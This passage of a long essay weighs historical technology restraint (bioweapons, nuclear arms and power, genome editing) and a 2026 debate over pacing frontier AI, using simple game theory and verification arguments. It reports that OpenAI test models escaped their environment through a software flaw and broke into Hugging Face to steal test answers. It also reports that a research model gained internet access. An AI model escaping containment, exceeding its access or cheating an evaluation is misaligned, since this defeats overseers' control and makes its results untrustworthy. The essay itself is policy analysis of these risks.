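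Researchers' decision to stop working toward mirror bacteria is the closest anyone has come to the relinquishment Joy wanted. But stopping was easier because nobody yet knows how to build a mirror bacterium and the researchers had plenty of other work to do. Restraint will be harder if ordinary progress in synthetic biology makes the last steps easy.

### Biological and nuclear weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the treaty banning them took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its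 senior scientists defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

The Biological Weapons Convention includes no inspections, so the Soviet leaders could cheat at little risk. They also suspected, wrongly, that the Americans were cheating. Still, the treaty and the taboo behind it achieved something. No government now admits to having biological weapons, and most have never been credibly accused of making them.

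Early attempts to prevent nuclear weapons had little success. In the late 1930s the physicist Leó Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep their work on fission secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One found that Szilárd's success was limited or ambiguous at best. Another argues that a leading AI developer could not keep its lead for long by secrecy, because Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first bombs.

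The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946, would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, apparently because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. According to one of the works that Hatz reviews, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The treaty, in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and obliges the other members not to acquire them.

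Nuclear weapons have spread much less than people once feared. India, Pakistan and North Korea have built them since 1970, Israel probably had them by then, and South Africa built a few and dismantled them. Ten states in all have built nuclear weapons, out of the 31 to 38 that Maas counts as having started or considered a programme. This comparison somewhat overstates how much restraint there was, since a government that only considered a bomb may have had little interest in one. Still, more than 20 states held back from building the weapon that Mechanize uses as its example of failure.

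#### Nuclear power

Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes the very different history of nuclear power. France built enough reactors to supply 70% of its electricity. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed its four plants by 1990. In a second referendum, after the 2011 Fukushima accident, 94% of voters rejected new plants. After the same accident, Germany decided to close its reactors, and it shut the last one in April 2023.

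The United States never banned nuclear reactors, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Apart from two units in Georgia, every American reactor that Heninger counts was begun by 1978. Korzekwa adds that builders usually learn to make things more cheaply with practice, and they lose that chance when a country stops building.

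Heninger estimates that if the United States had kept nuclear costs down and used nuclear power instead of coal for a fifth of its electricity, it would save $16 billion and about 20,000 lives a year. Replacing natural gas instead would save about 2,000 lives and very little money. American utilities have been switching from coal to gas for years, so the benefit lost by not using more nuclear power is now much smaller than his estimate for coal.

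These refusals are not permanent either. Belgium's parliament voted in 2025 to abandon its plan to phase out nuclear power.

| Case | Who restricted what | How long | What leaked | What ended or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists, a few kinds of experiment | July 1974 to February 1975 | No known breach of the pause; one in 1977 of the rules that followed | Agreement on precautions |
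| Gain-of-function research | US government, its own funding | October 2014 to December 2017; again since May 2025 | Exempted projects; private and foreign work | Case-by-case review in 2017; a funding ban in 2026 |
| Heritable genome editing | Dozens of countries, any resulting birth | Before 2018 to the present | Three children in China | Still in force |
| Biological weapons | Member states of a treaty, development and possession | Since 1975 | A huge Soviet programme until about 1992 | Treaty still in force; a defector exposed the Soviet programme |
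| Nuclear weapons | Member states of a treaty, spread beyond five states | Since 1970 | India, Pakistan, North Korea and, for a time, South Africa | Treaty still in force |
| Nuclear power, for comparison | Individual countries, by vote, law or costly rules | Decades | Other countries kept building | Some countries have reversed course |
| Mirror bacteria | Scientists, creation of a living cell; the US government, its own funding | Since December 2024; funding ban since 2026 | Nothing known | Not yet tested, since nobody can make one |

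### Does restraint need a substitute?

Barnett and colleagues think nuclear power was easy to constrain because coal, oil, gas and dams could do the same job at nearly the same price. They expect restraint to fail when a technology has no substitute and quickly gives its owners an overwhelming advantage, though people may manage to delay the technology. Their examples include nuclear weapons, the printing press, which Catholic monarchs censored without stopping Protestantism, and industrial machinery, which smugglers took out of Britain despite an export ban. In the 1990s the American government tried to control strong encryption as a munition but gave up within about five years as the software spread across the internet.

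In all these cases, governments failed to contain something that already existed, such as a design smugglers could copy or a program internet users could download. These cases are good evidence that governments will struggle to contain an AI model once somebody has released it, but much weaker evidence that they cannot stop a company from training it.

Several of the six cases fit the claim well. Parents at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead of edited. Chemists can make mirror-image drug molecules without a living mirror cell. No other method made human proteins as well as recombinant DNA, and scientists delayed it for only a few months. Gain-of-function research is weak evidence either way, because it gives nobody a quick fortune or a usable weapon.

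Weapons don't fit the idea that having a substitute makes restraint easier. The Soviet Union built biological weapons even though it already had thousands of nuclear warheads, an excellent substitute for anthrax as a deterrent. Conversely, most countries have neither nuclear nor biological weapons, although nothing else would frighten an enemy as much. Barnett and colleagues could fairly reply that many of these countries, such as Germany and Japan, are protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, which substitute for their own. But Sweden dropped its nuclear programme and South Africa dismantled finished bombs without a promise of protection from an ally.

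Geoengineering is also hard to reconcile with the claim. Korzekwa reports that it could prevent damage worth trillions of dollars a year for $1–10 billion, and no other way of limiting warming is nearly as cheap. Many governments could afford it, yet none has deployed it. However, the benefits would be spread over the whole world, so a government that acted alone would pay for it and take the blame but receive only a small share of the benefits.

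Who benefits from a technology seems to explain more of these cases than whether substitutes exist. People hold back more readily when nobody able to act can quickly keep most of the gain. Vaccine makers could not charge for all the lives that a faster trial would have saved. A country that builds a bomb, by contrast, gets all of its protection, so it is unsurprising that the most frightened states persisted in trying to build one.

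By that standard, AI will be harder to restrain than most of the technologies in Heninger's study. A commenter on *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* notes that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and might recover its costs a few years later, much sooner than the owner of a nuclear plant. But this financial advantage disappears if the system causes the harm that advocates of a halt fear.

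Drago objects that Mechanize's claim can't be proved wrong, since its defenders can say that any technology people refused must not have offered a decisive advantage. Estimating a technology's advantage separately from whether people refused it would avoid this problem. Heninger's figures are rough estimates of this kind, and they are evidence against the strongest version of the claim. Whether a substitute exists is also partly a matter of choice, because governments can pay people to develop one.

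### Problems with learning from these cases

Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint works. The atomic bomb is famous, but very few people have heard of the weapons that were planned but never built. Historians can't find an abandoned project that nobody recorded. People also tend to assume that abandoned projects would never have worked.

That assumption is often right, though, so the list of successes looks longer than it should. Nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect the crew, and long-range missiles made them pointless. Cancelling such a plane makes financial sense, but it is little evidence that an air force can resist a technology it wants. Maas was also looking for cases of restraint, so we cannot tell from his 160 candidates what share of dangerous technologies people resist, just as we cannot tell from a list of simultaneous inventions what share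 of inventions are inevitable.

Secret violations also make restrictions look more successful than they were. In 1985 a careful scholar might well have counted the biological weapons treaty as a success, although a secret programme had been violating it on an enormous scale for ten years. A blank in the "what leaked" column may only mean that no defector has revealed a violation yet. This is less of a worry for nuclear power stations, which are hard to hide, than for small biology laboratories.

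What counts as success also depends on the danger. Suppose 30 states each have a 70% chance of giving up a weapon, independently of one another. On average, 21 would give it up, an impressive result for a treaty against proliferation, but the chance that all 30 would is about 1 in 44,000. Korzekwa similarly notes that nuclear waste from two power plants is about twice as bad as from one, whereas a single AI system might endanger everyone. If one system can do that, the number of states that abstained from nuclear weapons is much less reassuring than it seems. However, the 30-state example exaggerates the difficulty of restraining AI, because few groups can build a frontier model and their choices are closely linked.

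Short track records also make it hard to judge how durable a ban is. A ban with a 26% chance of breaking down every year would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of lasting ten years, so a decade without a breakdown can't rule out a yearly risk nearly that high. Fifty years without one would rule out anything much above 6%. Even that assumes the risk stays constant, but for most of these technologies it grows as equipment gets cheaper and more people learn the methods. Barnett and colleagues raise the same concern about the track record of restrictions on human cloning, which has been feasible for only about one generation.

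None of the six cases shows a technology that people gave up for good. People may find it easiest to permanently refuse a technology that never became popular. *Technically Lost* cites Étienne Fortier-Dubois, a writer on the history of technology, who argues that very few kinds of technology have flourished and then vanished without anyone recovering or equalling them. But a temporary moratorium can still be useful. The one on recombinant DNA lasted seven months, which was long enough for biologists to agree on how to do the experiments more safely.

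## Can rival AI companies and states slow down together?

Whether rival AI companies and states can slow down together depends mostly on what one of them would gain by racing while the other waits. The biologists who paused their recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 lost little by waiting. But an AI company that waits may lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't, and the American and Chinese governments each fear what the other would do with a decisive lead.

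### Two games

Suppose two rivals each choose whether to race or to pace themselves, which means developing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Neither knows what the other will do. The last two columns show how well one side does in two versions of the game. Higher numbers are better.

| Its choice | Rival's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Pace | 3 | 3 |
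| Race | Pace | 4 | 2 |
| Race | Race | 1 | 1 |
| Pace | Race | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A side that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both slowed down. Promises don't help, because each side gains by breaking its own.

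The stag hunt differs only in the payoff for racing alone, which drops to 2 because the side that races might cause a disaster that harms both. If a side thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 3*p* from pacing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Pacing is better when *p* is above one half. Two sides that both want to pace may still race if each thinks the other is more likely to race than to pace.

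The risk of disaster can turn one game into the other. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 if all goes well and 0 if it ends in disaster. Racing alone is then worth less than 3 on average once the chance of disaster is above 25%, and only 2 when the chance is 50%. If a disaster would be much worse than falling behind, a smaller chance is enough. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). At 20%, racing alone is worth less than 3 if disaster is worth less than −1. At 10%, disaster has to be worth less than −6. Hinton was estimating the danger of AI in general, so these figures only illustrate how the result depends on both the chance of a disaster and its size.

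The size of the prize also matters, as does the chance that one side would notice the other cheating. Governments act on their beliefs about these things, right or wrong. A president who thinks that the winner of the AI race wins everything, and that the danger is exaggerated, will see the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

Both games treat the rivals as equals, which the United States and China are not. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, uses a model that includes the gap between the two sides and doubt about whether there is any prize to win. Depending on the conditions, both sides pause, both race, or both would like to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In another outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. According to the newspaper's columnist, this outcome ends in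 the model when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, but cutting its supply of chips does not end it.

### The companies ask for brakes

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment. The models found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the incident alarmed people throughout the industry.

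On 28 July, employees of the leading American AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter that Noah Smith later replied to. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted the US government to help prepare ways of slowing the whole field, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

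The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a count from the first evening of 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. These were about 10%, 3% and 2% of the people who listed each employer on LinkedIn. Most employees did not sign, but a surprising number of research leaders did. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

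Part of the appeal was that people could sign without agreeing on how bad things were. Nate Soares, who wants a complete halt, complained that this made the wording too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed as widely about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. It also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development.

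OpenAI then announced on 18 August a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success), according to a later Axios report, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. In early September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. In a post quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

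#### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei went further than the July statement and called for an immediate slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked as a collective and sacrificed themselves for the group. Amodei worried that a similar but more capable swarm might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

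By pacing, Amodei means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm it. He does not mean that training stops. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
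3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second is legally awkward because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei wants a waiver. By November, lawyers were publishing advice on the subject, including *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

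Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. But Noah Smith expects superintelligence to make this research obsolete at once. Amodei has the stronger argument if lessons from today's models still hold for much stronger ones, which nobody can yet confirm.

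Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes both posts. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that Musk proposed no policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, were opposed.

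#### Slowing down alone

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company gives those dates in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI later said that the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards.

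On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident led to the decision. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also started waiting 14 days after training each new model before using it to research the next one's capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let regulators block the training or release of models that lack adequate safeguards.

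Hours later, OpenAI published its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* finds that the two plans differ mainly in who decides. OpenAI would rely on an agreement between laboratories, but names no one to check compliance and no penalty for breaking it, while Amodei would rely on the law.

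OpenAI's plan is a promise to pace, which is enough in a stag hunt between companies that trust one another. A law with penalties also works in a prisoner's dilemma, because it lowers the payoff for racing alone. If a fine or a blocked release reduces the payoff for racing by 2, whatever the rival does, the payoff becomes 2 for racing alone and −1 for racing together, so pacing is always better. But Congress can impose such penalties only on companies within its reach.

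### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed on one limit, that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Xi and President Trump agreed to open a dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying that they particularly wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Both governments could support that goal without giving up anything in their race with each other.

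Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's essay. Trump called fear of AI a hoax and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called it a Cold War playbook. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a passage in which the newspaper also described the essay as an attempt to exclude China from global AI governance.

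Xi visited Washington two weeks later. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November. On 26 September, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said it led China by at least a year and that whoever is in the lead has no reason to open up their work, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026). In late November, the think tank Brookings held a public discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two countries were taking the dialogue and the channel forward. Neither country has committed to slowing down.

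A channel for sharing reports of AI incidents could still be useful. If a runaway agent from an American laboratory attacked a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate unless somebody told them otherwise. Shared reports could also change what each government believes about the danger. In the Leuven model, the laggard stops racing when that belief changes. The Indian columnist complains that Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

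Chinese officials already take some of the same dangers seriously. A national standards committee's safety framework lists the risks that AI will improve itself, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. But the framework is only guidance, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. Regulators may inspect those companies' training data and algorithms, but outside evaluators have no right to stay in the laboratory during training.

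The Brussels Times gives reasons for China to refuse a slowdown even if it accepts the danger. Chinese models appear to be closing the gap, and China is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States. If it agreed to a limit now, it would accept second place just as its advantages were starting to matter. Beijing might be more open to a limit that let the weaker side catch up first, but getting Washington to agree would be almost impossible.

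### If only America slowed

Trump refused on the assumption that China would overtake America if America slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a different conclusion. By release dates, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. The true gap is probably a couple of months longer, because American companies delay releasing their best models. America's leading laboratories also have about 16 times as much computing power as China's, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months.

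The think tank IFP estimates that Chinese laboratories make up about half of those 13 months through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain even more in other ways. For example, a laboratory that waits a few months can buy the same training data for far less and read about techniques that somebody else has paid to test. Much of China's progress therefore depends on American progress and would slow down with it.

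On these figures, American companies could apparently keep their lead through a moderate slowdown, but not through a long or drastic one. A sixteenfold difference in computing power is four doublings, so if computing power alone explains the 13 months, each doubling adds about three and a quarter months. If distillation still gained Chinese laboratories six and a half months, giving up half of their computing power would cut the American companies' lead from six and a half months to about three and a quarter, and a second halving would remove it. In practice, Chinese laboratories would probably gain less from copying models that were improving more slowly.

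Delaying the release of models would reduce the American lead even less. If American companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese laboratories would wait six more months for something new to copy. Delays would also protect the public from products that nobody has tested enough. But they would not slow progress inside the companies, and they would do little about AI that is dangerous during testing or that companies use privately to build its successor. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, was an unreleased prototype.

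American companies are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, America's lead should grow, leaving more time for safety work.

Political leaders have drawn the opposite conclusion from similar facts. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put America's lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Trump's own estimate of a year or more weakens his argument, at least against a short slowdown, because losing a few months would be less risky if the lead is that long.

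### What monitors would have to detect

For the longer slowdowns that require China's agreement, each side needs to know whether the other is cheating. A state could build a secret data centre or use a declared one for forbidden training. It could also keep its training runs within the agreed size while using AI agents to redesign the algorithms.

Amodei has suggested a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, modelled on the treaties that capped nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express columnist objects that satellite images can be used to count missiles and find large data centres, but can't show what the computers inside are doing. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions.

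Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* goes further and argues that any pacing agreement with China would be inherently unverifiable, so only America would slow down. This is too pessimistic about large data centres, which are hard to hide and could be opened to inspectors by treaty. But the worry is reasonable for algorithms and small projects, and so is doubt about whether China would let inspectors in.

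Monitoring doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that a side which paces has a chance *q* of catching its rival's cheating before the rival gains anything from it. It then starts racing too, so both get 1. A cheat can now expect 4 − 3*q*, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping the agreement once *q* is above one third. Monitoring also protects the honest side, which can expect *q* instead of 0 when its rival cheats. Pacing is then the better choice if the chance that the rival will pace is above

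(1 − *q*)/(2*q*)

If monitors catch half of all cheating, each side has to be more than 50% confident that the other will cooperate, as in the stag hunt. If they catch 90%, about 6% confidence is enough. Good monitoring can therefore replace most of the trust that the United States and China lack. But catching cheating in time is difficult. A government that finds an illegal missile has years to respond, while an AI project improving itself quickly might need only a few weeks to gain a lead that nobody could reverse.

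#### Measuring progress

The parties would also have to agree on what to limit. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier of AI. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Better models have lower perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

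Amodei welcomed this as a step toward a common measure. But Pachocki, who proposed it, admits that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses the gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures come from its private code, so outsiders cannot check them. A company could also meet a limit on perplexity and keep making its models more capable in ways perplexity does not measure.

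Evaluators inside the laboratories can see much more than a score. They could check whether staff were using a new model before its waiting period ended. In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR this kind of access. *An update on independent evaluators* says that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, praises the commitment but says that the companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. A Chinese inspector at Anthropic, or an American one at Alibaba, would surely face far stricter limits than a friendly nonprofit in California.

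#### Why chips are the best place to start

Algorithms and models are easy to copy and hide, but chips are physical objects that governments can track from the factory, as Peter Barnett recommends. Governments can do some of this tracking without a rival's permission. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing power, and that the Commerce Department track where American chips go.

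Few countries would have to take part at first. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore cover 90%, and adding the EU would make it 95%. By these figures, the United States has five times China's computing power, while ChinaTalk puts the ratio at 16 times. The difference may arise because ChinaTalk compares only the leading laboratories, but negotiators would need a better count than either.

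However, counting chips does not show what they are used for, and by Carlsmith's figures, better algorithms would let a much smaller rogue project catch up within a few years. Chip controls are therefore most useful for a slowdown of a few years, which is roughly what Amodei wants.

Chips also have two political uses that conflict. Under an agreement, each side would use them to check that the other was keeping its word. The United States already restricts chip exports to hold China back. Amodei wants tighter export controls and supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills on the subject. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese laboratories may soon also lose access to the computing power they rent abroad.

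Anthropic argues that a secure American advantage in computing power would make China more likely to engage on safety. If China were far behind, it might prefer an agreement to losing outright, but it might also see every inspection as a way to keep it behind, as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. On one reading of nuclear history, the superpowers cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each could destroy the other, which also counts against Anthropic's argument.

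### Are the companies serving themselves?

Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Critics answer that AI's leaders would profit from the regulation they seek. Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, so a limit on everyone's speed would help keep them ahead. The economist George Stigler argued half a century ago that industries usually acquire their regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

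They also face growing competition from cheap Chinese models. According to The Brussels Times, the American share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, has fallen from about 70% to 30% in a year. The newspaper accepts that the safety concerns are real, but points out that a slowdown that also bound China would preserve America's lead while it still has one. Others call Amodei's September essay marketing for Anthropic's public share sale, which raised $81 billion in November.

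Amodei replies that people have long accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators, and that it has given up revenue and parts of its lead for safety. He says nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies alone. He also wants any federal law to let states be stricter and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the rules. A company that only wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would hardly ask for those terms. Still, Anthropic can afford testing and resident evaluators much more easily than a start-up can, so the rules could protect the leading companies even if their motives are good.

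Anthropic's delay is better evidence of its sincerity than its essays, because Anthropic loses time whether or not anyone follows. If its nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up half its lead. Still, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, and one day's trading is weak evidence of what the delay will cost, but customers and investors may reward a reputation for caution. If so, pacing alone has a higher payoff than the 0 in the table, and a company might do it without waiting for its rivals.

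Thezvi objects that Anthropic is itself racing toward superintelligence, which encourages others to race, and that Amodei never explains why he believes anyone can build it safely. Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included those states. If he would, his disagreement with those who want to prohibit superintelligence is mainly about whether a pause could be verified. If not, it is about how dangerous the technology is and how much its benefits are worth.

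### How much choice anyone had

Mechanize's founders wrote in 2025 that people could only hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. Within a little over a year, OpenAI had paused work on its best models for eleven days and Anthropic had postponed its next one by at least six weeks. The Trump administration had also held models back, despite its talk of winning. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Companies and governments can evidently delay models, at least by weeks.

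These delays in 2026 neither confirm nor refute the argument, made by opponents of restriction, that if one company holds back, a rival will build the technology anyway. The delays were too short to test it, because a company that is three months ahead can lose six weeks and still lead. Also, nobody outside the other laboratories knows whether they sped up, slowed down or carried on as before while OpenAI was paused.

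The refusals by Trump and Xi are just as hard to interpret. Each would refuse in a prisoner's dilemma because racing is better whatever the other does, and in a stag hunt because he doesn't trust the other to slow down. The two leaders could reach a slowdown that both wanted to keep only if they were in a stag hunt, or if monitoring were good enough to create one. One government could test which game they are in by offering a limit on condition that both sides accept inspectors, and seeing whether the other refuses that too.

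A smaller test will come in January, when Anthropic is due to start training its next model. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety. By then, new models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese laboratories may show how much ground Anthropic lost in the first six weeks of the delay.

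## Can governments choose the direction of technology?

Anthropic's delay changes when its next model will arrive, but probably not what kind of model it will be. Advocates of steering also want to change what people invent, and economists have measured the effects of several government attempts to do so. Most of these attempts rely on induced innovation, an idea the economist John Hicks published in 1932. When something becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it or replace it.

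### Fuel prices and car engines

*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea on the car industry. It classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and patents on internal combustion engines as dirty. It counted only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States, to leave out minor ones.

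Aghion and colleagues calculated a separate fuel price for each of 3,412 firms from 1986 to 2005, based on where each firm had taken out patents before 1986. This let them compare firms with each other. Comparing only one year with another would prove little, because fuel prices often rise in many countries at once, along with much else that affects research. If one carmaker had patented mostly in the United States and another mostly in Germany, a rise in German fuel tax would matter more to the second. If the second then turned toward electric cars faster than the first, the tax would be a likely reason.

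Aghion and colleagues found that a 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. The evidence for a shift from dirty to clean patents is stronger than the evidence for a rise in clean patents. When they used fuel taxes instead of prices, only one of their three statistical methods showed a clear rise in clean patents, but in all three, clean patents increased relative to dirty ones.

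Firms also tended to stick to what they knew. A firm with 10% more past dirty patents produced over 5% more new dirty patents, but only about 1.4% more clean ones. This makes it hard to steer firms toward clean technology at first, but easier once they have clean inventions to build on. In a simulation that kept fuel prices at their 2005 level, clean technology caught up with dirty only well after 2030. With a permanent 40% rise in fuel prices worldwide, it caught up in 2020.

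In the data, which end in 2005, neither research subsidies nor emission standards had a measurable effect on clean patents. Subsidies may have done more since then. By 2024 more than a fifth of the new cars sold worldwide were electric or plug-in hybrids, most of them in China, where the government had subsidized both makers and buyers for years. Customers can also influence which technologies firms develop. In later work on 8,562 firms, Aghion and other economists found that a realistic increase in environmental concern, combined with stronger competition, could do as much for green innovation as a large rise in fuel prices.

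### Solar power

Drago's main example of steering technology is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. The price of solar modules fell by about 97% between 1980 and 2012. In 2018 Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik of MIT attributed about 60% of the fall to policies that enlarged the market. Germany, for example, guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years. The extra customers gave companies a reason to build larger factories and do more of their own research. The 60% figure probably slightly overstates the role of governments, since some buyers, such as the owners of satellites and remote telephone masts, needed no subsidy.

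A temporary subsidy can have a permanent effect if a technology gets cheaper as people make more of it. The price of solar modules has fallen by roughly 20% each time total production to date has doubled. Suppose a new energy source starts at four times the price of coal power and follows the same rule. It will match coal after a little over six doublings, when total production has reached about 74 times its starting level. Few people would buy it at the starting price, so without a subsidy it might never get that far. The government can end the subsidy once the price matches coal.

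Not every technology follows this rule. American nuclear reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them. Governments also back technologies that fail. In 1980 the US Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make substitutes for imported oil, largely from coal. Oil prices then collapsed, and the government closed the corporation in 1986 after it had achieved little.

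Drago also overstates the change when he says that renewables produce close to half of all electricity. In 2024 they made up about 46% of the world's generating capacity but supplied only about 32% of its electricity, much of it from hydroelectric dams that did not result from recent policy. Subsidies made cleaner technology cheap but did not make anyone give up coal, and the world burned a record amount of it that year.

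### The ozone treaty

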